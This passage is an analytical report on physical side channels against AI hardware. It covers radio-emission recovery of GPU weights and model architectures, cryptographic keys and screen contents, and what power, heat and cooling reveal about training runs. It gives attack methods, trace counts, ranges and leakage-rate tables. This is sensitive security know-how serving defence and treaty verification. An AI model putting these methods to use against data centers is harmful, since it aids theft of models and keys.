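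Horvath and colleagues call the test a proof of concept, write that exploiting the leak "is not yet practical" and expect metal shielding to stop it at a distance. A rack contains a lot of metal, but it also has vents and cables, and they did not measure emissions through a server case. At 25 cm with no glass, one million traces gave better results than two million had at 100 cm.

The antenna may also not have been in the far field. If the source is the 2.5 cm chip, the far field begins about 1 cm away, according to the formula 2D²/λ, but Horvath and colleagues point out that something other than the chip may be radiating. If the source were a whole card 30 cm long, the far field would begin about 1.5 m away, and their antenna was closer than that. It is therefore hard to predict how the signal would weaken beyond the distance they tested.

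Suppose the signal's power falls by the usual 20 dB for each tenfold increase in distance and the background noise stays the same, which are generous assumptions for the attacker. At 100 m the signal would have a ten-thousandth of the power it had at one metre, so the attacker would need about 10,000 times as many traces, or 20 billion. Collecting them at a thousand a second would take nearly eight months. A better antenna would help, but walls would make the attack harder. The attacker would recover only three weights, and would already know the weights next to them.

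### From the first layer to the last

Each trace can cover the whole calculation, so one set of traces can serve many weights. Multiplying these trace counts by the trillion or so weights in a frontier model would therefore overstate the number needed. Horvath and colleagues attacked weights one after another in the same BarraCUDA recordings. Even when they had to set some inputs to zero, they did not need new traces for each neuron in a layer, because all the neurons receive the same inputs.

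A well-funded attacker could record 20 million traces. A BarraCUDA trace of the first 16-bit layer contained 400,000 measurements, so 20 million traces would fill about 8 terabytes at one byte per measurement. According to BarraCUDA, extracting a full model would take more computing power than the researchers had, but a state or a well-funded company could obtain enough. The researchers also expected that deeper layers would not require more traces.

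Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote BarraCUDA, later tested that expectation and found that it did not hold. They simulated an attacker who sees the exact number of bits that flip at each step, without any noise. This attacker could recover a key from AES, the standard cipher, with fewer than ten traces, but still got some of the weights of a trained eight-layer image classifier wrong after 150,000 traces.

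One reason is that a classifier discards information instead of scrambling it as a cipher does. It turns thousands of pictures of dogs into the single answer "dog", so the numbers in its later layers tend to vary less from picture to picture. An attacker relies on that variation to tell a good guess from a bad one.

Rounding also makes the weights harder to recover. A chip that keeps only three digits would round both 512 + 0.31 and 512 + 0.32 to 512, so an attacker measuring the total could not tell which number had been added. In the simulation, about a quarter of the multiplications gave identical results for the true weight and the next possible value. Any remaining error also affects later layers, because the attacker uses the recovered weights to calculate those layers' inputs.

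A thief can tolerate many of these errors, though. One wrong bit makes a key useless, but a model with slightly wrong weights may work just as well as the original. When Qaiss and colleagues asked only for a copy that was as accurate as the original, they needed far fewer traces:

| Network | Layers | Noise-free traces for an equally accurate copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
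| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

In these experiments, the number of traces needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of weights seemed to matter little. The count quadrupled between 8 and 11 layers, and at that rate ResNet-18 would need about 2 million traces. Extending this trend to large language models would be guesswork, because it comes from a handful of image classifiers, and large language models often have around a hundred layers and a different design. But it is a reason to doubt that an attack that succeeds on a model's first layer will also succeed on all the later ones.

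A small amount of noise raised the number of traces needed by up to a factor of a hundred. At a realistic noise level, the first layer alone took more than 10 million traces, roughly as many as the BarraCUDA team needed for their hardest 16-bit weights. Kraken's way of combining calculations might reduce that number, and attackers may find better methods. Qaiss and colleagues consider the full recovery of exact weights under realistic conditions an open problem.

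The simulation also shows that the random weights used in earlier experiments made the attack look harder than it would be against a real model. In a network filled with random weights between −5 and 5, as in BarraCUDA, the numbers overflowed from the fourth layer onward and the attack failed completely. In the trained network, the attacker got much deeper, especially when using natural images instead of random inputs.

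### Why language models are harder

The close-range Kraken attack depended on setting inputs to zero. Users of a language model can't do that, because they supply text. The model looks up each token (a word or part of a word) in a fixed table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. Users can choose the tokens but can't change the numbers in the table. Horvath and colleagues conclude that attacks with chosen inputs will not work against language models.

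They describe an alternative that only requires the other inputs to stay constant. If seven of the eight products in a register never change, the attacker can treat their sum as one unknown 32-bit number and guess it together with the target weight. The attacker must then search about 44 bits, or 22 trillion combinations, for each weight.

An attacker with 100,000 GPUs, each making a quadrillion comparisons a second, would need roughly 28 years to test 22 trillion combinations for each of a trillion weights, checking every guess against 4,000 averaged traces. If the attacker could isolate each weight and test only 5,106 values for it, the search would take a fraction of a second. Separating one weight from the others in the same sum is therefore a much bigger obstacle than the size of the model.

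The 28 years is an upper bound, since an attacker could reuse what he had already learned. But he would first have to keep seven inputs fixed while varying the eighth, which the embedding table normally also prevents. Horvath and colleagues mention forcing the bits to a constant value with a technique such as a laser, but concede that this may not be very practical. The only other option they see is to attack the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores. They left this attack for future work because they could not determine exactly how those units add up their results.

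Extracting weights is also harder when the whole model is secret. The attacker in Kraken already has an open model, including its embedding table, and wants only the small set of additional weights trained to fine-tune it with a method called LoRA. For ten million additional weights, the imaginary cluster would finish the 44-bit search in about two and a half hours. But a frontier developer usually keeps the embedding table secret along with the rest of the weights. An outsider who sends such a model a prompt would not know the numbers that enter the first layer, which the method starts from. He would have to get the table some other way or solve for it along with the weights, and none of these experiments attempted either.

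Some of the differences favour the attacker. Operators often store weights in 8 or even 4 bits to save memory, which leaves fewer values to guess for each weight. Some newer work also targets prompts and answers instead of weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), for example, concerns recovering them from small devices.

### In a data center

None of these teams tested a data-center GPU. BarraCUDA says the attack should extend to one but would take more resources. An attacker would have to locate the GPU's multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units, and check each for a useful signal. The Jetson Nano has one multiprocessor and the Orin Nano has eight, while a large GPU has more than a hundred. If a model kept all of them busy, Horvath and colleagues suggest recording them in parallel with several probes.

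The probes would have to get past the cooling system. A heat sink or a cold plate (a metal block with liquid flowing through it) sits directly on top of a data-center GPU. Removing it from a running chip that draws a kilowatt would shut the chip down or destroy it. Kraken warns that removing the heat sink could easily cause damage even on an RTX 4090. However, a cold plate may not cover every part that leaks. On the Orin Nano, BarraCUDA's main probe picked up no GPU signal from the surface of the chip, and the results came from capacitors beside it. It is unknown whether the capacitors on a data-center board leak in the same way.

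An attacker could in principle hide a probe near those capacitors before delivery, as the Soviets did with their typewriter implants. At BarraCUDA's sampling rate, the probe would produce about 10 gigabytes of data per second, so it would have to process most of that on the spot or send it out over a very fast link. Someone able to install such a device might do better to tap the lines that carry the weights.

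Timing is another difficulty. In a laboratory, the attacker decides when the network runs and what it processes. In the Kraken tests on the RTX 4090, Horvath and colleagues used batches of 32 or 128 copies of the same input. A commercial service combines requests from many customers into a batch, and the attacker knows only his own. He would also have to work out which GPU handled his request and when. The GPU's clock frequency also changes with its load, and in the tests it rose from 2,565 to 2,865 MHz with the larger batch. The team could still detect the leak at the original frequency, though it was slightly weaker.

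The distant receiver also blurred events together. It took 4 million samples a second, while the GPU ran more than 2.5 billion clock cycles a second, so each sample covered about 640 cycles. A wider-band receiver could separate events better but would let in more noise.

None of these studies measured how neighbouring GPUs affect the attack, so their effect has to be inferred. A frontier model is usually too big for one GPU, so operators split it across several. The neighbouring GPUs then process different weights, and their emissions are noise to an attacker targeting one GPU. If a distant antenna received all 72 GPUs in a rack equally strongly and their emissions outweighed all other noise, the attacker would need roughly 70 times as many traces as for a single GPU. A probe next to one chip would pick up much less of this noise, because fields weaken steeply with distance at close range.

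A popular model runs in many copies, and GPUs that hold the same part of it use the same weights. Kraken became more efficient by adding up 16 calculations that shared a weight, and in theory an attacker might do the same with 16 GPUs. But he would have to know what every copy was processing, and mostly they would be answering other people's questions. The GPUs also run on separate clocks, so their waves would sometimes add up and sometimes cancel. The copies would therefore normally obscure one another's signals. They would strengthen the signal only if the attacker controlled or knew most of the workload and could align the recordings afterwards.

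During training, copies of the model also process different data at the same time, but the weights change after every step, so an attacker can't average measurements of the same weight over millions of runs. The attacker is also unlikely to know the training data passing through each GPU. This method is better suited to a finished model that answers requests for months with the same weights.

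## What else could radio emissions reveal?

Radio emissions can reveal the design of a neural network from several metres away. They can also reveal cryptographic keys and the text on a screen, though at distances that are shorter or less well established. A network's design is much easier to observe than its weights, because an eavesdropper only has to identify what kind of calculation the GPU is doing and how long it takes, while reading a weight requires detecting tiny differences between runs of the same calculation.

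### The design of a model

A model's architecture is the number, types and dimensions of its layers. A GPU divides each step of the calculation among its cores and waits for all of them to finish before it starts the next step. Its activity drops sharply during the wait, so a recording of that activity looks like a row of humps separated by dips. Each type of step has a characteristic shape.

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recorded this pattern with a $3 magnetic sensor placed within a few millimetres of the GPU's power cable. They trained a neural network on recordings of 500 known designs to label each moment of a new recording with a type of step. Other networks estimated the dimensions of each layer. A final calculation adjusted these estimates so that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input.

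On an Nvidia Titan V, the method labelled 96.8% of the moments correctly and recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. Many of the test networks were random designs, so the victim's model did not have to belong to a known family. But the attacker needed to know the size of the model's inputs and to practise on a similar GPU. The signal depended on the type of operation, not the numbers involved, so this sensor could not have read the weights.

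The magnetic field around a cable fades quickly, but the GPU's memory clock emits a radio signal that carries further. The signal's strength changes slightly each time the GPU reads or writes its memory. *CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) reports detecting this signal at around 1,700 MHz from an RTX 2080, a gaming card. The signal stood out when the card ran a neural network but not when it was idle, so an eavesdropper could tell that the GPU was busy.

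Manufacturers deliberately vary the clock's frequency to spread its energy over a wider band and meet limits on radio interference. Liang and colleagues measured the variation on a card of their own and reversed it, which let them filter out much of the noise. From 2 m away, they could then identify the main layers of two well-known image classifiers by eye, even through a 16 cm drywall partition. The length of each layer's segment of the signal gave a clue to its size. In one set of measurements, a layer with 32 filters took about 14,200 samples and an otherwise identical layer with 64 filters took about 27,500. The researchers call these results preliminary and give no overall success rate.

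In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues extended the range to about 6 m with a receiver that fits in a backpack. Radio recordings are laborious to label, so they trained their system mostly on records of their own GPUs' memory activity, which rises and falls with the radio signal. They tested it on 260 designs that were not in its training data. At 1 m, it labelled 97.6% of the moments in the recordings correctly and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right, averaged over five consumer GPUs.

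Layer accuracy for one of those cards fell from 97.1% at the standard distance to about 87% at 5 m and 42% at 7 m. Putting the receiver in the next room, behind wood, glass or concrete, lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. A preliminary test with a dish antenna worked from more than 10 m.

These percentages make the recovered designs look more accurate than they are, because long layers fill most of a recording. In the Titan V test, about three quarters of the labelled moments belonged to a single type of layer, so a system could score well and still miss many short steps. Xiao and colleagues also counted the corrections needed to turn each recovered sequence into the true one, and found an average of 14 for every 100 steps. The recovered designs may still be good enough for a thief, since four that the researchers trained from scratch were almost as accurate as the original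 models.

However, they used the original training data. A thief who learns the design of a frontier model would still have to train it. The design is more useful as an aid to other attacks. It helps an attacker build a stand-in model for developing inputs that fool the real one, and the attacker needs it before extracting weights by the correlation method.

Some attacks recover much less than this. Yarom, Weissbart and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Architecture Extraction on Edge GPU*, ran 15 popular image networks on a Jetson Nano and found that the networks were easy to tell apart by their emissions. Picking one of 15 known designs yields less than four bits of information, and a company's unpublished design would not be on the list. Researchers at North Carolina State University report an attack that needs no prior knowledge of the architecture. According to PYMNTS's *AI Signal Vulnerability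 May Invite Model Theft*, it reached an accuracy of up to 99.91%, but it used a probe placed near the chip, a small Google processor called an Edge TPU.

Even Xiao and colleagues' system must have been trained on the relevant types of layer. It is therefore most likely to make mistakes on an unusual layer that the developer invented, which might be the most valuable part of the design.

None of these experiments involved a rack of data-center GPUs. Xiao and colleagues recovered variants of BERT, an early language model, and the repeating blocks of Llama were visible in their recordings. But they left models that run on several GPUs to future work, and suggested using one antenna for each GPU. Neighbouring GPUs may interfere less here than in an attack on weights. When an operator splits every layer across eight GPUs, all eight do the same kind of step at the same time, so their signals should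 rise and fall roughly together. If each GPU handles different layers, or serves different customers, the patterns will blur together.

### Cryptographic keys

The correlation method is much better suited to recovering keys than weights. A 128-bit AES key has far too many possible values to try in turn, but the first stage of the cipher handles the key one byte at a time. An attacker who can see that stage in the emissions can test 256 values for each of the 16 bytes, or 4,096 guesses in all.

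Wrong guesses for an AES key byte are also easy to reject, because changing one bit of the byte changes the predicted signal completely. That helps explain why the simulated attack by Qaiss and colleagues needed far fewer traces to recover an AES key than to recover a network's weights.

Recovering cryptographic keys from electromagnetic emissions is an established technique, and Xiao and colleagues list keys among the secrets that earlier researchers obtained this way. It is much less clear how far away this would work against a server. Attacks on model design work at 5 m, but they are a poor guide to the range for keys. They follow activity averaged over a tenth of a millisecond, while a processor can encrypt a block of data in a few billionths of a second. Detecting activity that brief requires a receiver with a much wider bandwidth, which also lets in more noise.

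The attacker would at least have many decryptions to record. AES handles data in blocks of 16 bytes, so a server that decrypts a terabyte of weights under one key uses that key about 62 billion times. Horvath and colleagues used 2 million recordings to get hints of three weights from a metre away. A thief who has already copied the encrypted file may also know the cipher's input at each step, which the correlation method requires. However, a fast server decrypts many blocks at once, and it may decrypt them only when it loads the model. At 10 gigabytes per second, loading a terabyte takes less than two minutes, and the thief would have to be recording then.

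Radio emissions could also expose the keys that protect the weights, depending on where the operator decrypts them. The weights can stay encrypted in storage, but an ordinary GPU needs them unencrypted to multiply by them, so some chip has to hold a working key while the model loads. The key might be in the server's main processor, storage drive, network card or GPU, all of which share a metal case that leaks radio emissions. The master key, which unlocks the working keys, can stay in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys that the operator can put in another room and shield separately.

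Frequently changing the working key gives limited protection, because a thief who already has a file encrypted under an old key can open it by recovering that key.

### Operators' screens

Radio emissions could also reveal what is on the screens of data center staff, which can show passwords, design documents and internal messages. Wim van Eck's 1985 attack read the displays of his day this way. A modern HDMI cable is harder to read because it sends each colour value as a ten-bit code. It also uses paired wires whose fields nearly cancel, so only a weak field escapes.

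Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-TEMPEST*, reconstructed text from this remainder. Their test monitor showed 1,600 by 900 pixels at 60 frames a second, so each colour channel carried about a billion bits per second. Their radio took at most 50 million samples per second. Each sample therefore mixed many bits together, and recovering the exact bits was impossible. Instead, they trained a neural network on distorted captures paired with the original screen images. The network learned what web pages and documents usually look like and used this to fill in the detail missing from the signal.

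Existing software got about 92% of the characters wrong on the same signals. The new system got 35% wrong after training on real captures alone, and about 30% after training on both real and simulated captures. The researchers argue that a human reader could work out most of the remaining text from context.

That works for ordinary prose but much less well for a password. If each character has a 30% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of reading a random 12-character password correctly is about 1.4%. An attacker could record the screen for longer, but the network may well repeat the same mistakes. It also did badly on symbols that were rare in its training data, and its error rate in one example rose to 50% when the team changed the monitor's resolution.

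Fernández and colleagues placed their antenna "somewhat close" to the cable but give no distance. They were trying to improve the picture, not extend the range. They say an attacker could use either a large directional antenna on the other side of a wall or a small one hidden near the cable. Their set-up resembled the hidden antenna, which somebody would have to carry into the room.

Shielding the compute hall would not stop this attack, because the people who administer the servers mostly work in control rooms and offices, and the screens and keyboards worth protecting are there.

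### How long each would take to leak

All these secrets are small enough to leak through a very slow channel. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers how inspectors could enforce an international agreement on AI by monitoring a data center whose owner might cheat. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposes tolerating a few kilobits per second of hidden traffic, because stopping all of it would be much more expensive. It calculates that leaking a 70-billion-parameter model at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years.

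The table repeats that calculation for other secrets and adds two faster rates. They come from an experiment cited by MIRI, in which a compromised computer transmitted 300 kilobits per second by radio at very close range and 100 through a 15 cm concrete wall. The weights are stored at 8 bits each, and the figure of ten kilobytes for a model's design is again only illustrative.

| Secret | At 5 kilobits per second | At 100 kilobits per second | At 300 kilobits per second |
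| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, one trillion parameters | 50 years | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| Weights, 70 billion parameters | 3.5 years | 65 days | 22 days |
| Model design, ten kilobytes | 16 seconds | under a second | under a second |
| 256-bit key | a twentieth of a second | 3 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

The faster rates were reached with hostile software sending the signal, so they are cautious upper bounds, rather than estimates, for accidental emissions from an uncompromised machine. Hostile hardware, or many compromised servers transmitting at once, could exceed them. A hundred channels of 5 kilobits per second each would transmit the trillion-parameter model in about six months, if a receiver could separate the channels.

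A cap on the leakage rate therefore protects weights well but keys hardly at all. To keep a trillion-parameter model from leaking within a year, a defender has to hold total leakage below about 250 kilobits per second. Protecting a 256-bit key for the same year would require a limit of one bit every 34 hours, which is about 31 billion times lower. When a signal is already well below the noise, the information it can carry falls in proportion to its power, so reaching the lower limit would take about 105 dB of extra attenuation.

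Protection against emanations is therefore most justified for the equipment that handles keys and the workstations of the people who control those keys. It is less justified for a model's design. A design would leak quickly, but an engineer can also memorize it and leave, so shielding it makes sense only once the developer has tightly limited who knows it. Protection is least justified for the weights, as long as nobody has planted software or hardware to transmit them.

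Most of the equipment that handles keys is small and easy to move away from the GPUs, except for the chip that holds the working key while a model loads. To protect that chip too, an operator has to shield at least some of the servers, or find a way to decrypt the weights elsewhere and bring them in over a protected line.

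## What do power draw, heat and cooling reveal about training?

The power draw of a large AI data center can reveal that its owner is training a model, how long each training step takes and when the run stops. It reveals almost nothing about the weights. The radio attacks on GPUs worked only within a few metres, but a power feed extends past the fence and connects to parts of the grid that other customers share. Most of the evidence comes from measurements inside data centers and from simulations, because few researchers have measured a site from outside.

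### Why a whole site swings

To train a large model, a developer spreads copies of it over many GPUs and gives each copy different data. In every step, the GPUs calculate how the weights should change to fit their own data better. They then exchange and average the results to keep the copies identical, and start the next step together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, 2025) reports that a GPU can draw close to its maximum power while it calculates and close to its idle power during the exchange. Its power also drops when the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a failure.

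No GPU can start the next step until the slowest one has finished, so tens of thousands of GPUs speed up and slow down together. Choukse and colleagues recorded the power draw of racks of Nvidia H100 servers during a large training job. Most of the energy in the fluctuations lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds to three per second. They write that a single data center's power draw can swing by tens of megawatts in extreme cases, but they cite a supplier's account of xAI's 100,000-GPU cluster for that figure.

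Servers that answer customers' requests have no such common rhythm, so their fluctuations partly cancel. The total variation grows in proportion to the number of GPUs if they vary in step, but only with the square root of that number if they vary independently. If each of 50,000 GPUs varies by 300 watts, the total variation is 15 MW when they are in step and about 67 kW when they are independent, more than 200 times smaller.

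### From one GPU to the substation

Suppose a training run uses 50,000 GPUs with a maximum power of 1 kW each.

1. At full power, the GPUs draw 50 MW.
2. According to Choukse and colleagues, GPUs account for more than half of a server's power. If their share is 60%, the servers draw about 83 MW.
3. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centers. The whole site therefore draws 100 to 125 MW.
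4. During the exchange, the GPUs' power falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use a model in which it falls by about 30%, or 15 MW here. If each GPU fell to 200 watts instead, the drop would be 40 MW.

The rest of the site draws roughly constant power, so the load at the substation would fall by 15 to 40 MW and recover about once a second. Each drop is between an eighth and two fifths of the site's total load.

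The size of the drop is the most uncertain number in this calculation. Developers try to overlap computation with communication, which makes the drop shallower. Equipment between the GPUs and the substation could also absorb some of it. The capacitors in an ordinary server power supply store only enough energy for a few hundredths of a second, but batteries can store much more. Kimpson and colleagues write that claims about what reaches an outside meter remain predictions until someone measures both ends at once.

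### The utility and the neighbours

The utility is best placed to observe the site's power draw because it already meters it. Choukse and colleagues report that utilities compare planned and actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A 15-minute average covers hundreds of training steps, so it shows how busy the site is but not the timing of the steps.

Utilities also have good reason to install faster meters. A large load that swings at the wrong frequency can make transmission lines and turbine shafts resonate, and the shafts can eventually break. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused a grid oscillation of about 200 MW that stopped only when the plant went offline. A foreign agency could get a fast meter's readings by bribing a utility employee or hacking the utility's records, without needing its own sensor.

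When a data center draws more current through a shared line or transformer, the voltage there falls slightly, so other customers can also detect some of the swing. Nvidia acknowledges that sudden changes in a data center's load can cause spikes or sags in other customers' supply.

*Rented Oscillations* (2026) describes a test of this on one of the world's 20 most powerful supercomputers. With the operator's permission, the researchers made several of its processor nodes switch between high and low load once a second. The mains voltage in their laboratory, about 1 km away and served by the same substation, began to oscillate at the same rate. The oscillation measured 0.2 volts from peak to trough, less than 0.2% of ordinary mains voltage.

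The nodes were only a small part of the machine, which reportedly had batteries and flywheels that would have absorbed some of the swing. A training run that fills a whole site would produce a much bigger signal. But the researchers chose a clean rhythm and knew when it started. A large AI campus is also likely to have its own connection to the high-voltage grid, where the same swing moves the voltage less. The experiment shows that a computer's load can be detected from a kilometre away, but the researchers did not identify a training run.

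### Tenants in the same building

Some data centers rent space to several companies, which install their own servers but share power and cooling. This may let one tenant track another's activity.

Islam and Ren (2018), in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, used voltage to track other tenants' power use. A server's power supply contains a circuit that switches 40,000 to 100,000 times a second to shape the current it draws. The switching leaves a fast voltage ripple on the shared line, and the ripple grows as the server uses more power. By measuring the ripple at one of their own servers, they could track the other tenants' use with a delay of about a second. Their estimate had a correlation of more than 0.90 with the true load.

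They tested this in a prototype of a small data center. Such centers usually have a capacity of around ten kilowatts, while the GPU site in the example above draws about ten thousand times as much. They also extended the study to the three-phase wiring of large shared data centers. But the ripple shows only the neighbours' combined power, not what they are computing.

Heat is a slower and less reliable guide. In a hall that doesn't separate hot air from cold, some of the air leaving one rack drifts a few metres into another. *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) combined temperature readings with a model of this airflow to estimate the neighbours' load. In experiments based on recorded power data, the method detected 54% of the moments when the load was high enough for an attacker to exploit, and 53% of its detections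 were correct. *Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018), from the same group, reported a similar detection rate using fan noise.

Islam and Ren note that server heat takes a minute or longer to reach the sensor, which would completely hide the rhythm of training steps. The method also fails if the operator encloses the hot air. Liquid-cooled GPU racks should leak even less, because the liquid removes most of the heat before it reaches the air. If a developer occupies a whole building, there are no other tenants inside to measure its heat.

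### Satellites, permits and water bills

Anyone can estimate the size of a large AI data center from public records. *Methodology* describes how Epoch AI finds sites through news and satellite images, then looks for permits and company disclosures. From these it estimates each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Its database covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of power for computing equipment.

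Cooling equipment provides much of the evidence, because almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. An operator can put GPUs in a plain building, but the chillers that remove the heat are large and usually stand outside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* claims that its own method of combining images with permits and hardware specifications gives capacity within "surprisingly narrow margins". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images.

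Permits can provide information that the images lack. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that Epoch studied Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio using land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment. Epoch estimated the site's power at about 691 MW.

These sources reveal much less about what a site is doing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry estimates 237 MW of computing power, equivalent to 199,000 H100 GPUs, but marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". A chiller shows the most heat the operator expects to remove, but it looks much the same in an ordinary photograph whether the GPUs are training a model, answering queries or idle.

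A satellite with a thermal camera might be able to tell a busy site from an idle one, since a site using 100 MW releases nearly 100 MW of heat. How accurately it could do this is conjecture. Weather affects the temperature of the equipment, and a satellite in low orbit can observe a site only briefly on each pass.

Heat measurements could not reveal individual training steps. If a cooling loop contains 1,000 tonnes of water and the heat entering it falls by 15 MW for 0.3 seconds, the water temperature changes by about a thousandth of a degree. An hour-long halt in training might still be detectable.

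Water use gives an even slower signal. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules, so a site that removed 100 MW of heat entirely by evaporation would need about 3.6 million litres a day. At such a site, a monthly water bill would indicate the average load. The estimate fails at a site with dry coolers, and hot weather can raise the bill even if computing doesn't change.

### Telling training from inference

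Power recordings can be used to distinguish training from inference very accurately if the sensor is close to the GPU. Much of this research is meant to help inspectors enforce international agreements on AI, since they can't trust readings from software that the data center's owner controls.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, a data-center GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings, which covered training and inference with 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been 55% accurate.

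The main sign of training was a brief dip in power when the GPU updated the weights. Power dips because the update spends much of its time moving data to and from memory, and inference has no such update. Accuracy fell only slightly when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate from 10 million to about 39,000 measurements a second.

That is still thousands of times faster than a typical site meter. A site meter would also have to detect a different signal, because the large power swing comes from GPUs waiting for one another. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of training changed a single A100 GPU's power draw by only about 0.4%.

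One detector looks for training runs in the power draw of a whole site. The rhythm of a real run drifts as hardware slows down or overheats, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The detector divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and finds the strongest frequencies in each. It then looks for the path through the pieces that best follows a strong frequency without large jumps. In tests on simulated power data, it found at least 96% of training runs when the owner did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of recordings that had no large training run.

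The detector needs at least two measurements a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a time τ multiplies a swing of frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging a 1 Hz power swing over half a second leaves 64% of its amplitude. Averaging over one second covers a full cycle and removes the swing, so an ordinary billing meter would miss it.

The 96% result comes from simulated data centers. The researchers based the simulated training on published measurements, but they designed the simulated inference themselves and did not check it against a real site. Some inference jobs also run in regular cycles and could look like training. Even in the simulation, a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording means about three false alarms a day, so an observer would have to wait for a signal that persists. Owners can also disguise training, but the disguises that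 worked best in the simulation made training much more expensive.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose another approach, in which inspectors record the signatures of permitted workloads and investigate anything that looks different. They say it is unclear how much a given workload's signature will vary.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether supply current can reveal training, using one H200 and a small language model. The detector, fitted only to reference recordings of inference and idle periods, flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 GPUs each had a monitor with that false-alarm rate, inspectors would get about three false alarms a second. The method also fails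 if the reference recordings are incomplete or the owner has corrupted them.

Unlike an inspector, a spy can't clamp a probe onto each GPU or ask for a reference recording, but the owner is probably not disguising the workload. The simulated results suggest that a spy who can read a fast meter at the site boundary could usually tell that a large training run is under way.

### Steps, restarts and weights

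The length of a step gives a rough idea of the amount of computation in it. A standard approximation for training is

6 × N × B = G × R × T

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, B the number of tokens per step, G the number of GPUs, R the number of calculations each GPU completes per second, and T the length of the step. If an observer knows that 50,000 GPUs each complete 400 trillion calculations a second, and sees a new step every five seconds, then N × B is about 1.7 × 10¹⁹. The observer still can't tell whether, for example, N is a trillion and B is 17 million, or N is half a trillion and B is 33 million.

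The length of the run may be more useful to a rival. At the same speed, a 90-day run would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations, a total that is a fair guide to how ambitious the new model is. An observer could estimate the number of GPUs from satellite images and the length of the run from power data.

Restarts should be easy for the utility to see. When a failure halts the job, all its GPUs stop together until they have reloaded the last checkpoint. In the example, the load would drop by about 40 MW for several minutes. A rival who saw frequent drops could infer that the run was going badly. But none of these researchers followed a real run from outside, and an operator could hide the drops by giving the waiting GPUs other work.

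Measuring a site's power draw is too slow a way to extract a model's weights. If the meter has a bandwidth of 10 Hz and the signal is a thousand times as strong as the noise, the Shannon–Hartley formula allows about 100 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take roughly 2,500 years.

| Inference | Who could make it | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site exists, and its size | Anyone with satellite images and permits | Done routinely, though the margins of error are the estimators' own |
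| The site is busy | The utility or a co-tenant | Routine for the utility; shown for co-tenants in a small prototype |
| The site is busy | A satellite with a thermal camera, or a reader of water bills | Follows from physics; accuracy is conjecture |
| Training or inference | Someone with a probe on a GPU's cable | Shown on single GPUs |
| Training or inference | Someone with a fast meter for the whole site | Simulated |
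| Step time | Someone with a fast meter, or perhaps a neighbour on the grid | Measured at the racks; outside, shown only with an artificial load |
| Restarts and length of the run | The utility | Follows from physics |
| The weights | Nobody | The channel is far too slow |

### Smoothing the load

Apart from preventing spying, operators have a strong reason to smooth these swings, because utilities may refuse a load that endangers the grid. Ordinary power-line filters can't smooth them, since they have to let the mains current through and the swings are changes in that current. Choukse and colleagues compare three methods that work.

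One is filler computation. Their program, Firefly, monitors each GPU and starts pointless matrix multiplications when its activity drops. It can keep a GPU at maximum power all the time. It slowed the training job by less than 5%, but wasted energy and took up many CPU cores.

Nvidia built a similar function into its GB200 hardware. The operator sets a minimum power draw for the GPU and limits how fast the draw can rise or fall. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of the GPU's rated power, the job used 10.5% more energy. For a job that averages 75 MW, that is about 8 MW of extra power, which would cost about $4 million a year at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour.

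This doesn't flatten the load completely. The minimum can't go above 90% of rated power, and short peaks can still reach 110%, so a swing of up to 20% of rated power can remain. With 50,000 GPUs of 1 kW each, that could be up to 10 MW. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a filter that removed half of the swing near the training rhythm barely affected detection. Smoothing that satisfies a utility may therefore still leave a swing that a spy with a good meter could detect.

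Batteries or capacitors in the racks can work better because they waste little energy, charging while the GPUs wait and discharging while they calculate. Suppose each GPU draws 1,000 watts for 0.7 seconds and 200 watts for 0.3 seconds. To keep the rack's power draw constant, the storage has to supply only 168 joules per GPU in each cycle. For a rack of 72 GPUs this is about 12 kilojoules, less than a phone battery holds. It is harder to make the storage charge at about 40 kW and repeat the cycle 86,400 times a day.

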